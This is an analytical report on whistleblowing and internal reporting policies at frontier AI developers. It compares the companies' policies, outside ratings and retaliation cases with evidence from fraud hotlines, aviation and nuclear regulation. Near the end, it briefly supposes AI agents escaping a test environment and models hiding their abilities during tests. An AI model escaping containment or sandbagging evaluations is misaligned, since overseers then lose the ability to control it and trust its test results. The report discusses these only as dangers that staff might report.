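| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of evidence | January 2026 | March 2026, with older details | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 | Late 2025 |
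| Is the policy public? | Yes | Only the part on breaches of its safety framework | Only Google's code of conduct | Only a code of conduct and a harassment policy | No |
| Who has protection? | Staff, contractors and other service providers; former staff in the EU | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners, suppliers | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners, suppliers | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners, suppliers | Not stated |
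| Anonymous reports? | Yes, with replies through the hotline | Yes, with replies | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, through a hotline | Yes, but no stated technical safeguards |
| Who handles reports? | Compliance, legal, personnel or security staff | The Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2024 framework | Compliance, legal and personnel staff | For AI risks, a governance team and two AI executives (planned) | Compliance and legal staff |
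| Does the board see reports? | Some serious ones | Updates on major breaches, under the 2024 framework | A board committee shares oversight | Not mentioned in the planned AI procedure | Not among the listed recipients |
| Is retaliation forbidden? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in general terms |

Google told the institute that its policy was public because its code of conduct is public. The institute disagreed because the detailed rules are in internal documents.

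xAI's policy was the narrowest. It covered only violations of law, so a warning about a dangerous but lawful release fell outside it. The company also said that its policy did not list any specific forms of retaliation. These answers may be out of date, because SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and xAI did not answer that year's questionnaire.

In spring 2026, Meta was still developing its procedure for reporting AI risks. Reports would go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. A report about a rushed release could easily concern a decision that one of them made, and Meta did not describe a separate route for that case.

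OpenAI's published *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) forbade the company's personnel to try to identify anyone who used its hotline anonymously. The main text of the 2026 version does not contain that ban. OpenAI now says it cannot use the hotline's metadata to identify a reporter and promises to respect requests for anonymity. The assurance about metadata is useful, but the old ban also covered attempts to identify someone from the content of a report.

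The 2026 version also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation, much as ISO's definition does. But a manager who wants to punish a tester will probably call the punishment feedback, and the policy includes no way to tell the two apart.

The Future of Life Institute found much less from Chinese developers. It found no public whistleblowing policy from DeepSeek, and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions in the institute's questionnaire. Alibaba's code of ethics tells employees to report violations to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation, but the detailed rules are not public. The institute cautions that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary safety commitments partly because they work under different regulatory expectations. The lack of a public policy is therefore weaker evidence about DeepSeek than it would be about a Californian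 company.

The index does not cover Microsoft or Amazon. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 lets employees report concerns about the framework through the company's existing channels, anonymously if they wish and with protection from retaliation. Amazon's company-wide code of conduct forbids retaliation for good-faith reports. US law also requires the board audit committees of listed companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to accept anonymous complaints from employees about accounting. Employees have no similar guaranteed route to the board for warnings about dangerous models.

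### Reports that a company broke its own framework

OpenAI and Anthropic both let staff report a breach of the company's safety framework without first showing that it was illegal.

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy lists noncompliance with the company's Preparedness Framework as an example of an AI safety concern. It also lists intentional violations of the company's AI safety policies as misconduct. A skipped test could fall under either heading, and OpenAI handles the two differently.

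| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the company | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| Acknowledgement | Normally within two business days | No deadline |
| Update | Normally within 30 days | When the review ends |
| Possible escalation | The board's audit committee | Senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee |
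| Later check on the reporter | Possible after 30–45 days, for some types of case | None mentioned |

Suppose a tester reports that OpenAI released a model without a test that she thinks the framework requires. If an executive knew the test was compulsory and skipped it, this is misconduct, and an investigator should decide whether the executive broke the policy. But the executive may say the framework allowed an exception. The company could then treat the report as a safety concern, find that the right people had made the decision with enough information, and close the case without deciding whether the framework required the test.

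The tester could ask for a misconduct investigation, but she would have to suggest that the executive breached the framework intentionally, which she may not know. A better policy would treat every alleged breach of the framework as a compliance question and consider intent only when deciding on discipline. SB 53's monthly updates partly make up for the missing deadlines, but only for reports that the law covers.

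Escalating a concern may not resolve it. OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises on the framework. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. The board's safety committee is more independent of the executives, but the compliance team and the experts it chooses decide whether a concern reaches the committee.

Anthropic has a separate policy for breaches of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In the October 2024 version, it promised that staff could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the framework. It also promised to investigate possible breaches, correct proven ones and regularly update the board on substantial cases. Staff would be able to take reports about the officer's own conduct to a board member.

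In late 2025 Anthropic told the institute that its detailed reporting policy was not public, although its *Voluntary Commitments* page summarised it. Anthropic published the policy that December, after Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that publication was imminent. The article also questioned how much of OpenAI's earlier policy was public relations, since OpenAI published it after the damaging row over its exit contracts.

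In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy internally, adding reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might violate the RSP. Informal questions could matter more than they seem, because an employee who is unsure what the framework requires can ask before accusing anyone, and the company learns that a passage is unclear when it gets the same question several times.

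In its first review of the published policy, in December 2025, AIWI welcomed Anthropic's commitment to "measure and verify compliance" through monitoring and internal and external reviews. But AIWI could not tell how the policy fitted with Anthropic's other internal rules, or on what basis the company treated reports of RSP breaches as legally protected. Anthropic says a broader internal policy covers violations of law and of its other rules, but that policy is not public.

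Breaking a commitment that appears only in the RSP may not violate any law, including SB 53, because Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described the RSP as voluntary. An employee who reported the breach would depend on Anthropic's own promise for protection, unless she could also point to a danger that the law covers.

Vague frameworks also give staff fewer clear breaches to report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development.

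This problem has since grown. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's change reduced what staff could report as a breach, in the same months that the company improved its reporting channel.

### What the outside ratings measure

The institute's analysis is the most detailed public rating of these policies. It scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, grouped into five categories. The items are drawn from ISO 37002, the EU directive and other guidance, with some additions for AI.

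| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Running and checking the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

xAI scored 1.0, Alibaba and the French developer Mistral 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai 0. The institute gives no points where it has no information, so a zero can mean either a poor policy or a private one.

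The ranking of the top three means very little. OpenAI got 0 for letting investigators exchange messages with an anonymous reporter, although its policy describes such exchanges. Full marks on this item would raise its overall score to about 5.6, level with Google. Other scores look too generous. OpenAI got 10 for acknowledging reports within seven days, but its deadline applies only to reports of misconduct. Meta got 10 for protecting reports of framework breaches, although its procedure for such reports was still in development.

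The scoring can also penalise a company for publishing its policy. In the 2025 questionnaire, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ticked a box claiming full protection for disclosures to outside parties, including journalists and regulators. On the related item in the 2026 index, protection for going to the media, Anthropic scored 0, OpenAI 5 and Google 10. The institute does not explain the difference, but it could check Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims against their published policies. OpenAI's policy treats media leaks as misconduct and mentions protection for public disclosure only in its EU appendix. Outsiders cannot check Google's claim in the same way because its policy is not public.

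On deadlines, by contrast, Google had ticked the strongest option, under which it would acknowledge a report within seven days and give a final outcome within 90, but it still scored 0 for acknowledgement and 2 for feedback in the index. Perhaps the institute wanted better evidence, but then it is hard to see why it accepted a ticked box for the item on the media.

In the category scores, all four companies do reasonably well at telling people where to report and promising not to punish them, but badly at handling reports once they are made. None of the nine companies got any points for checking for a year after an investigation whether the person who reported had faced retaliation, keeping a secure record of each case, or having the system independently certified. Only Google got any credit for letting people appeal an investigation's outcome.

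Seven experts separately graded the companies on governance and accountability. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+, Alibaba a D- and the other four an F. The grades cover company structure and past disputes as well as whistleblowing, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was "speak-up culture", or whether staff can raise concerns freely. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, the part that includes culture, was 20%, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 75%. Most companies could improve a lot by adopting commitments that a competitor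 has already made.

In the study, the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. If a framework puts no one outside the product teams in charge of checking compliance, an employee who notices a breach has no obvious person to tell.

The study measures whether a commitment appears in writing, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect what a company does. A company could score well for speak-up culture by promising one, even if its testers did not feel able to disagree with their managers. Because the scores are based on frameworks, a company can also lose credit for protections it describes elsewhere, as OpenAI does in its Raising Concerns Policy.

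AIWI, which runs the Publish Your Policies campaign, distinguishes two levels of transparency. A company reaches the first by publishing its policy and the second by publishing evidence of how well the policy works. AIWI argues that unless companies publish this information, neither insiders nor the public can judge whether internal systems deal with risks effectively. A company could reach the first level with a bad policy, because the levels measure only openness. Publication still helps, because people can see flaws like those in OpenAI's two procedures only if they can read the documents.

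AIWI also assesses the content of OpenAI's policy. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* summarises its criticisms, which include unclear separation between the people who handle reports and the company's lawyers, personnel staff and executives. AIWI also notes that OpenAI does not promise to keep attorney-client privilege from shielding its investigations. If an investigation run by lawyers confirms a tester's warning, the company could argue in a later retaliation case that the findings are confidential legal advice. The tester might then have to prove again what the company had already established.

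These three sources are not fully independent. AIWI supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies, and SaferAI, the organisation behind Stelling and colleagues' study, supplied evidence for the institute's assessment of safety frameworks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sits on the institute's panel and supports AIWI's campaign. Because of these ties, agreement among the three adds less confidence than agreement among independent sources would.

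### Evidence of use

Outsiders cannot judge whether people use a channel without knowing how many reports it receives, what they concern, how many the company upholds and what happens to the people who made them. The Future of Life Institute looks for such figures and gave no company credit for them. It names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among the large companies that are very open about their internal reporting systems. Some such companies publish yearly statistics, so publication is feasible. Outsiders would probably learn little about AI safety from company-wide totals, since most reports at a large company concern matters such as harassment, expenses or conflicts of interest.

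Several bodies hold the missing figures, or should:

- OpenAI's compliance team tracks every concern it receives, so it could count them by type and outcome.
- Anthropic should have results from the monitoring and reviews it promised in its policy.
- The directors of large developers should receive reports and responses every quarter under SB 53.
- California's Attorney General holds the reports that covered employees send to the state, and must publish anonymised information about them from 2027.
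- The EU's AI Office knows how many people have used its whistleblower tool.

The number of reports alone could still mislead. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings and to use the formal channels if that fails. If it disclosed that it had received four formal safety reports in a year, the low number could mean that managers had resolved every other concern or that staff did not trust the hotline. It would help to know how many of the four concerned the framework, whether any delayed a release, and whether the people who sent them still worked there a year later.

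Surveys could show whether staff know about the channels and trust them. The institute suggests that at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, which is a more specific standard than the GPAI Code's example on surveys. Its evidence on the nine companies consists of disputes, contracts, leaks and public statements, and includes no survey results.

An outside group can also survey staff, as AIWI did in 2025, but recruiting respondents is difficult without a staff list to sample from. The people who reply may be more worried about safety than their colleagues, and the most frightened employees might not reply at all. Such a survey can identify reasons employees stay silent, but it cannot reliably show what share of a company's staff trusts the hotline.

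Without figures, reviewers have to rely on public disputes. The institute's panel thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta, the clearest example, got full marks for listing prohibited forms of retaliation, but it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she could owe $50,000 for each breach. Her case is not about AI safety, but a Meta engineer deciding whether to speak up could reasonably give it more weight than the policy.

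Claims of retaliation are not always upheld. Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google in the UK, reported a manager for sexual misconduct towards clients, and Google later dismissed him for gross misconduct. She claimed that the company had then retaliated by making her redundant, but an employment tribunal dismissed her claims. Her report seems to have led to action, but a reviewer who counted only allegations of retaliation would have recorded it as a failure.

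In 2021, an Alibaba employee wrote a post accusing her manager and a client of sexual assault, after the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba dismissed the manager only after the post spread on its internal network and on Chinese social media. A few months later it also dismissed the employee, accusing her of spreading false information.

Neither of these cases concerns a dangerous model. The best-documented internal warning about AI safety, from two OpenAI employees before the Hugging Face breach, apparently did not change the company's plans. No public case clearly shows that a report through a formal channel caused an AI company to delay a release or repeat a test. The lack of such a case is only weak evidence that this never happens, because if an engineer reports a skipped test and the company quietly runs it, neither has much reason to tell anyone, whereas a dismissed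 engineer may sue or talk to a journalist.

A lack of reported retaliation is just as hard to interpret. The institute found no publicly reported retaliation at Anthropic since mid-2025, and none at DeepSeek at all. This could mean that managers treat people who raise concerns well, that nobody dares to raise them, or that disputes stay private. Such findings can also go out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence six days before Devin Kim sued xAI and about four months before it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers.

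## Whether such channels work in other industries

AI companies have published almost no figures on their reporting channels, so most evidence on whether channels work comes from hotlines at other companies, fraud cases, workplace safety complaints, aviation and nuclear power. People who cite this evidence often merge four separate claims: that channels and protection lead to more reports, that the reports reveal real problems, that organisations with more reports suffer less harm, and that the law protects people who report. There is good evidence that people report more when retaliation would hurt them less. The evidence that a hotline prevents harm is much weaker, and US whistleblower law has a poor record of helping people whose employers have already punished them.

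### Retaliation costs and the number of reports

Ideally, an experiment would protect randomly chosen workers from retaliation and compare them with the rest. Without one, researchers look for changes in how much retaliation would hurt workers that individual employers did not cause. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in US unemployment benefits, which reduce the income workers lose if they are fired. After benefits rose, employees filed more safety complaints with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. The effect appeared mainly in firms with weak employee relations and internal controls, where retaliation is more likely. This supports the explanation that fear of retaliation had kept employees from complaining.

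According to a seminar abstract for *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by an estimated 36.9%. This figure is extrapolated from the effect of unemployment benefits, which replace only part of a wage for a limited time. Such benefits would make little difference to someone like the AI engineer in the earlier example, who stood to lose $2.25 million. Smaller losses from retaliation probably lead to more complaints at AI companies too, but the size of the effect may differ.

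Fear also affects which reports people make. Dahl and Knepper (2021), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, studied harassment charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces US job discrimination law. When North Carolina halved its unemployment benefits, the charges became over 30% more selective, which suggests that people with less clear-cut cases stayed silent. They also found that Google searches about workplace harassment rose relative to charges filed during the Great Recession, so few charges did not mean that harassment was rare.

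Financial rewards can also encourage people to report wrongdoing. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that whistleblowers filed more lawsuits after appeals court decisions made these rewards more attractive. The government also joined a larger percentage of the lawsuits, so the extra cases were not simply weak ones. Neither SB 53 nor AWPA offers a reward.

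These studies measure the effect of lowering the risks and raising the rewards of reporting, not the effect of opening a channel. A channel can also fail because employees don't know about it. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) notes that employees are often unaware of regulators' programmes or unsure that a regulator would investigate.

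### Where the 40% figure comes from

Supporters of AI whistleblower laws often cite a statistic about fraud. Ganz and Koch write that whistleblower protections "surface 40% of fraud", compared with 16.5% for internal audits, and cite a 2018 law review article. The figures probably come from the 2016 *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. In that edition, tips uncovered 39.1% of cases and internal audits 16.5%. The figures in the 2018 edition are 40% for tips but 15% for internal audits.

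The survey counted tips from anyone, whether or not a law protected the person who gave them. Employees supplied 51.5% of the tips, customers 17.8% and vendors 9.9%. Employees' tips therefore detected about 20% of the frauds (39.1% × 51.5%), or up to about 26% if every anonymous tip came from an employee. That is still more than internal audits detected, but the gap is much smaller than the quoted figures suggest.

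ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest edition, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of these frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). Tips were almost three times as likely as internal audits to uncover a fraud (CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*). In 2006, the Journal of Accountancy reported that tips uncovered 34% of frauds and internal audits 20%. The way people send tips has changed more than the share of frauds that tips uncover. Telephone hotlines received 39.5% of tips in the 2016 edition, but in 2026 the phone accounted for 23% and web-based reporting for 46%.

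Even an accurate share of detected cases doesn't measure what a channel achieves. Suppose 100 frauds are under way at a group of companies. Audits find 20, tips find 20, and nobody discovers the other 60, so tips account for half of the detected cases. The companies then cut their audit budgets. The next year, out of another 100 frauds, audits find 5 and tips again find 20. The share detected by tips rises to 80%, although tips reveal no more fraud than before and total detections fall from 40 to 25. The share also doesn't show whether, without the tips, an audit would have caught the same frauds a month later.

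ACFE's comparison of organisations with and without hotlines has a similar weakness. In 2016, tips detected 47.3% of frauds at organisations with a hotline and 28.2% at those without. But 74.1% of organisations with at least 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 25.7% of smaller ones, and larger organisations were also much more likely to have an internal audit department. Hotlines probably bring in some additional tips, but these figures can't show how many.

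*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined who reveals large frauds. It started from securities class actions against US companies with over $750 million in assets, excluded cases that looked frivolous, and drew on about 800 news items for each of the remaining 216. Employees revealed 17% of these alleged frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). In healthcare, where False Claims Act rewards are more often available, employees revealed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries.

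This study also covers only frauds that became public, and it credits whoever first exposed each one. For Enron, it credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the Enron executive who had warned the company's chairman internally. This design leaves out internal warnings that companies acted on quietly, which are the main successes one would hope for from an internal channel.

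### Whether the reports reveal real problems

The best evidence again comes from the study of unemployment benefits. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that higher benefits led to more complaints and also to more violations found and more penalties, so people who had kept quiet out of fear seem to have had real problems to report. One weakness is that an inspector who visits because of a complaint may find an unrelated violation.

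Companies' own records offer similar evidence. In NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026), companies substantiated more than half of the reports in nine of 24 categories, with the highest rate, 83%, for imminent threats to people, animals or property. NAVEX sells hotline systems. The companies judge reports about themselves, so a company that doesn't want to find a problem can record the report as unsubstantiated. An imminent physical threat is also easier to confirm than a flaw in a test of an AI model.

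Most hotline reports have little to do with dangers to the public. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) used NAVEX's data to analyse nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Human resources issues such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of reports, and workplace safety 8.1%. Accounting made up only 0.7%, although the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the channels because of accounting scandals.

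NAVEX (2025) gives a median of 1.57 reports per 100 employees in both 2023 and 2024. At that rate, an AI company with 3,000 employees would receive about 47 reports a year. If warnings about models were as rare as accounting reports, it would get one about every three years. Its hotline staff would have almost no practice in handling them, which is a good reason for a separate process with specialist staff.

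### Whether more reports mean less harm

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. An earlier version of the study is summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). In that version, a one standard deviation increase in use of the internal reporting system (a fairly large difference between companies) was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less in settlements.

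Stubben and Welch's explanation, that reports let managers fix problems early, is plausible, but well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The earlier version also found that companies with weaker corporate governance used their systems less, so differences in management could explain part of the result. All the companies had a NAVEX system, so the study compares companies that received more reports with those that received fewer and can't show what happens when a company opens its first hotline. Fines and lawsuits are also costs to the company, and these could fall while the danger to the public continued, for example if a manager used an early warning to settle a claim privately.

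A study of workplace injuries has a stronger design and measures harm directly. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) examined an exception to at-will employment that US courts adopted in different states at different times. It barred employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for injuries. Only California had the exception in 1970, but 15 states had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. The researchers compared changes in injuries between states that had adopted it and states that had not, and estimated that it reduced injury and illness rates by 11–13%. Employers' compliance with safety rules also improved.

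The study's main weakness here is that the exception covered compensation claims as well as whistleblowing, so the study can't isolate the effect of people reporting hazards. The court-made exception let workers seek punitive damages, which can be very large. Protections passed by state legislatures had less consistent effects and worked best where employers faced heavy penalties for violating them. These findings on penalties are the best available support for adding fines to AWPA, which currently has none.

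*When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* concludes that deterring worker complaints makes workplaces less safe. This finding is relevant to AI staff on employer-sponsored visas, though a well-paid engineer is less vulnerable than many other immigrant workers.

### More problems or more trust

A rise in reports can be good or bad news. Suppose a company with 2,000 employees receives 30 reports one year, close to NAVEX's median rate, and 60 the next.

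| | Year 1 | Year 2, if problems doubled | Year 2, if trust doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems that staff notice | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Share they report | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Reports | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Problems nobody reports | 70 | 140 | 40 |

The company receives 60 reports whether staff trust has grown or problems have become more common, but 40 problems remain hidden in the first case and 140 in the second. To tell which has happened, it needs a measure of problems that does not depend on staff coming forward. At an AI company, an auditor could check a random sample of releases each year for skipped tests. If the rate of skipped tests stayed the same while reports doubled, growing trust would be the more likely explanation.

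The share of reports that a company substantiates is a less reliable guide. Suppose the company confirmed 18 of the 30 reports in the first year (60%) and 30 of the 60 in the second (50%). The rate fell, but the company found 12 more real problems. Dahl and Knepper's results show how the rate can also rise while a company finds fewer problems, because frightened people report only their strongest cases. A company that substantiates nearly every report may therefore have employees who are afraid to report without overwhelming proof.

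In January 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. The next month, a group of experts, convened on Congress's orders after two earlier fatal crashes, questioned whether Boeing's reporting systems ensured open communication and freedom from retaliation. In April, Boeing said employee reports had risen by more than 500% compared with 2023 and presented this as progress towards a culture without fear. That may be right, but the rise could also have come from alarm after the accident, management's appeals for reports or a larger number of known defects.

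### Whether the law helps people who report

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a useful test because AWPA has the same burden of proof and would also send complaints to the Labor Department. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined every decision the department made on retaliation complaints in Sarbanes-Oxley's first three years. OSHA, the part of the department that first investigates complaints, resolved 361 cases and found for the employee in 13 (3.6%). Administrative judges, who hear appeals, found for the employee in 6 of 93 (6.5%).

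Most employees lost before anyone decided whether their employer had retaliated. OSHA rejected 66.7% of cases, and the judges 95.2%, because the employee had missed a procedural step or the case fell outside the act's terms. A third of those who lost before a judge had missed the 90-day filing deadline, which Congress doubled in 2010. Others worked for a private subsidiary, or had reported general fraud instead of securities fraud. In the few cases where judges considered what caused the dismissal or other punishment, employees won 55.6% of the time. OSHA found for employees in only 10.7% of such cases, and Moberly concluded that it had tended to misapply the burden of proof.

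The study's main limitation is that it covers only people who filed a complaint. Some probably had weak claims, and the figures don't measure how many employers the law deterred from retaliating. Later official figures were no better. According to OSHA data published by the Center for Public Integrity (2011), the agency upheld 21 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and dismissed 1,211 between 2002 and May 2011. That is a rate of under 2%, but it leaves out settlements, which give some employees money or their jobs back without a ruling. If both counts use the same definition, OSHA ruled for only about eight more employees in the almost six years after Moberly's study period.

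This suggests that definitions in AI legislation matter as much as the burden of proof. AWPA's long time limit avoids one of the problems Moberly found. But officials would still have similar grounds for dismissing a complaint without asking why the employer punished someone, because AWPA requires the employer to have failed to "appropriately respond" to a danger and may not cover outside evaluators.

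Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley protections had increased employees' role in revealing fraud. Over the same period, the share of cases revealed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%, after a new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. The comparison covers only a short time after the reforms, so it could have missed a slower effect on employees. Of the employees who revealed a fraud under their own names, 82% alleged that they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. These cases were major scandals, so the rate for ordinary reports may be much lower.

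These results can be consistent with the fall in injuries that Johnson and colleagues found, because a law can discourage retaliation by making employers fear a large award, even if most claimants lose. Sarbanes-Oxley offers reinstatement and compensation but no punitive damages, so employers have less to fear from it.

There is little comparable evidence on the EU Whistleblowing Directive. U4, an anti-corruption resource centre, cites Stubben and Welch in support of internal channels, but their data come from American companies. In its 2024 report on the directive, the European Commission checked whether member states had put the directive's rules into national law and found gaps, including in protection from retaliation. It did not measure whether reporting had increased or retaliation had fallen.

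Many countries passed their laws too late to provide a long record. The directive's deadline was December 2021, but Germany's law took effect only in July 2023, and the EU's Court of Justice later ordered the country to pay €34 million for the delay. The directive asked the Commission to assess the effects of national laws by December 2025. The statistics it requests from member states cover reports to authorities, so they can't show whether companies' internal channels work.

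### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing at the same place after a similar misunderstanding about when it was safe to descend. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed for warning other airlines.

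The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason to distrust it, since the FAA could suspend their licences for the mistakes they described. In 1976 the FAA therefore transferred the collection of reports to NASA, which has aviation expertise but does not regulate or employ airline pilots.

A report goes through several steps:

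1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes what happened and gives contact details on a part of the form that NASA can separate from the rest.
2. Expert analysts read the report and may call the person to ask questions.
3. NASA returns the contact details with a dated receipt and removes identifying information from the report.
4. If the report shows a hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it. It adds many of the reports to a public database.

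The receipt gives people a personal reason to report. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it will not fine her or suspend her licence, provided that she sent the report within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on her record, and the protection does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached.

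People in aviation have sent more than two million reports to NASA's confidential reporting system, recently about 100,000 a year, and NASA says it has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. This is strong evidence that people trust the system. How many accidents it has prevented is harder to establish, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. NASA warns that the number of reports on a subject does not show how common the problem is, since people choose whether to report.

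The system mainly protects people from the regulator. It protects them from an employer only by keeping the names of people who report secret. If an airline fires a mechanic for complaining to managers, NASA can't get the mechanic's job back. NASA also can't order an airline to change anything.

### The nuclear regulator and the Millstone plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1996 policy statement encourages power companies to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise concerns and managers review them promptly, prioritise them by their importance for safety, and tell the employee the outcome. It encourages companies to offer a way of raising concerns outside the normal chain of command, and suggests that a company in a dispute over possible retaliation keep the employee on full pay and benefits until the facts are clearer.

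The statement is not binding, but a separate NRC rule forbids plant operators and their contractors from retaliating. The NRC can fine a company for breaking the rule or take action against its licence. An employee who faces retaliation can ask the Labor Department for reinstatement and back pay. Workers can also take safety concerns directly to the NRC, which publishes the number of allegations it receives about each plant.

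The NRC can also intervene before proving retaliation against any individual. In 2016 it sent the Tennessee Valley Authority a letter about a "chilled work environment" among operators at the Watts Bar plant, who did not feel free to raise concerns. No US authority has comparable oversight of how AI companies treat staff who raise concerns.

At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, internal reporting and the regulator both failed. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, noticed that crews at one reactor routinely moved all of its fuel into a storage pool during refuelling, although the plant's safety analysis assumed they would normally move about a third. The fuel gives off a lot of heat, so Galatis questioned whether the cooling system could cope if something went wrong.

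He spent well over a year trying to persuade managers to deal with the problem before going to the NRC, where he learned that officials had known about the practice for years. In August 1995 he joined a public petition against the company, and in March 1996 *Time* put the story on its cover. By then the plant's other two reactors were also closed or about to close, as wider problems emerged.

The NRC then required a vote of its commissioners before any of the reactors could restart, and in October 1996 it ordered the company to have independent outsiders oversee how it handled employees' safety concerns. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the one whose refuelling Galatis had questioned never reopened.

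Galatis easily found people to tell, but they had reasons not to act. Moving fuel more slowly would have lengthened expensive shutdowns, and NRC officials would have had to admit that they had tolerated the faster transfers. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach apparently had a similar experience. A channel at an AI company therefore needs a recipient who can delay a release and who did not approve the practice being reported.

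### What carries over to AI

An independent body that receives reports should be useful in AI for the same reason as in aviation. With technical expertise but no power to punish, it could collect warnings from several developers, remove names and tell other developers about shared dangers. If one company's agents escaped from a common type of test environment, its competitors could check their own environments before the same thing happened to them. At present, a company may choose to keep such a failure private, as airlines could before 1976.

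Aviation's immunity is harder to copy. The FAA can offer it because it licenses individual pilots, but AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to worry about being fired or sued over confidential information. Developers could promise not to discipline staff who promptly report honest mistakes, such as giving an agent too much access, and legislators could protect people who send confidential details to the independent body. As in aviation, developers' promise should exclude deliberate misconduct.

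Removing names from reports also protects people less well in a small industry. A report about a confusing instruction from air traffic control could come from any of thousands of pilots, whereas the details of an AI test can point to one company and a handful of its staff. The independent body might have to wait for similar reports from several developers before publishing details, which would delay the warning.

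The biggest difference is in how easily people can recognise a problem and how easily someone else can check it.

| What the person sees | Can she recognise the problem? | Can the recipient check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A false invoice | Usually, from company records | Yes, from the same records |
| An aircraft below its assigned altitude | Yes, from the instruments | Often, from radar data |
| A release without a promised safety test | Yes, if she knows about the promise | Yes, by asking for the results |
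| An agent outside its test environment | Usually, from the logs | Yes, with access to the logs |
| Signs that a model hides its abilities during tests | Rarely with confidence | Only with specialists and access to the model |

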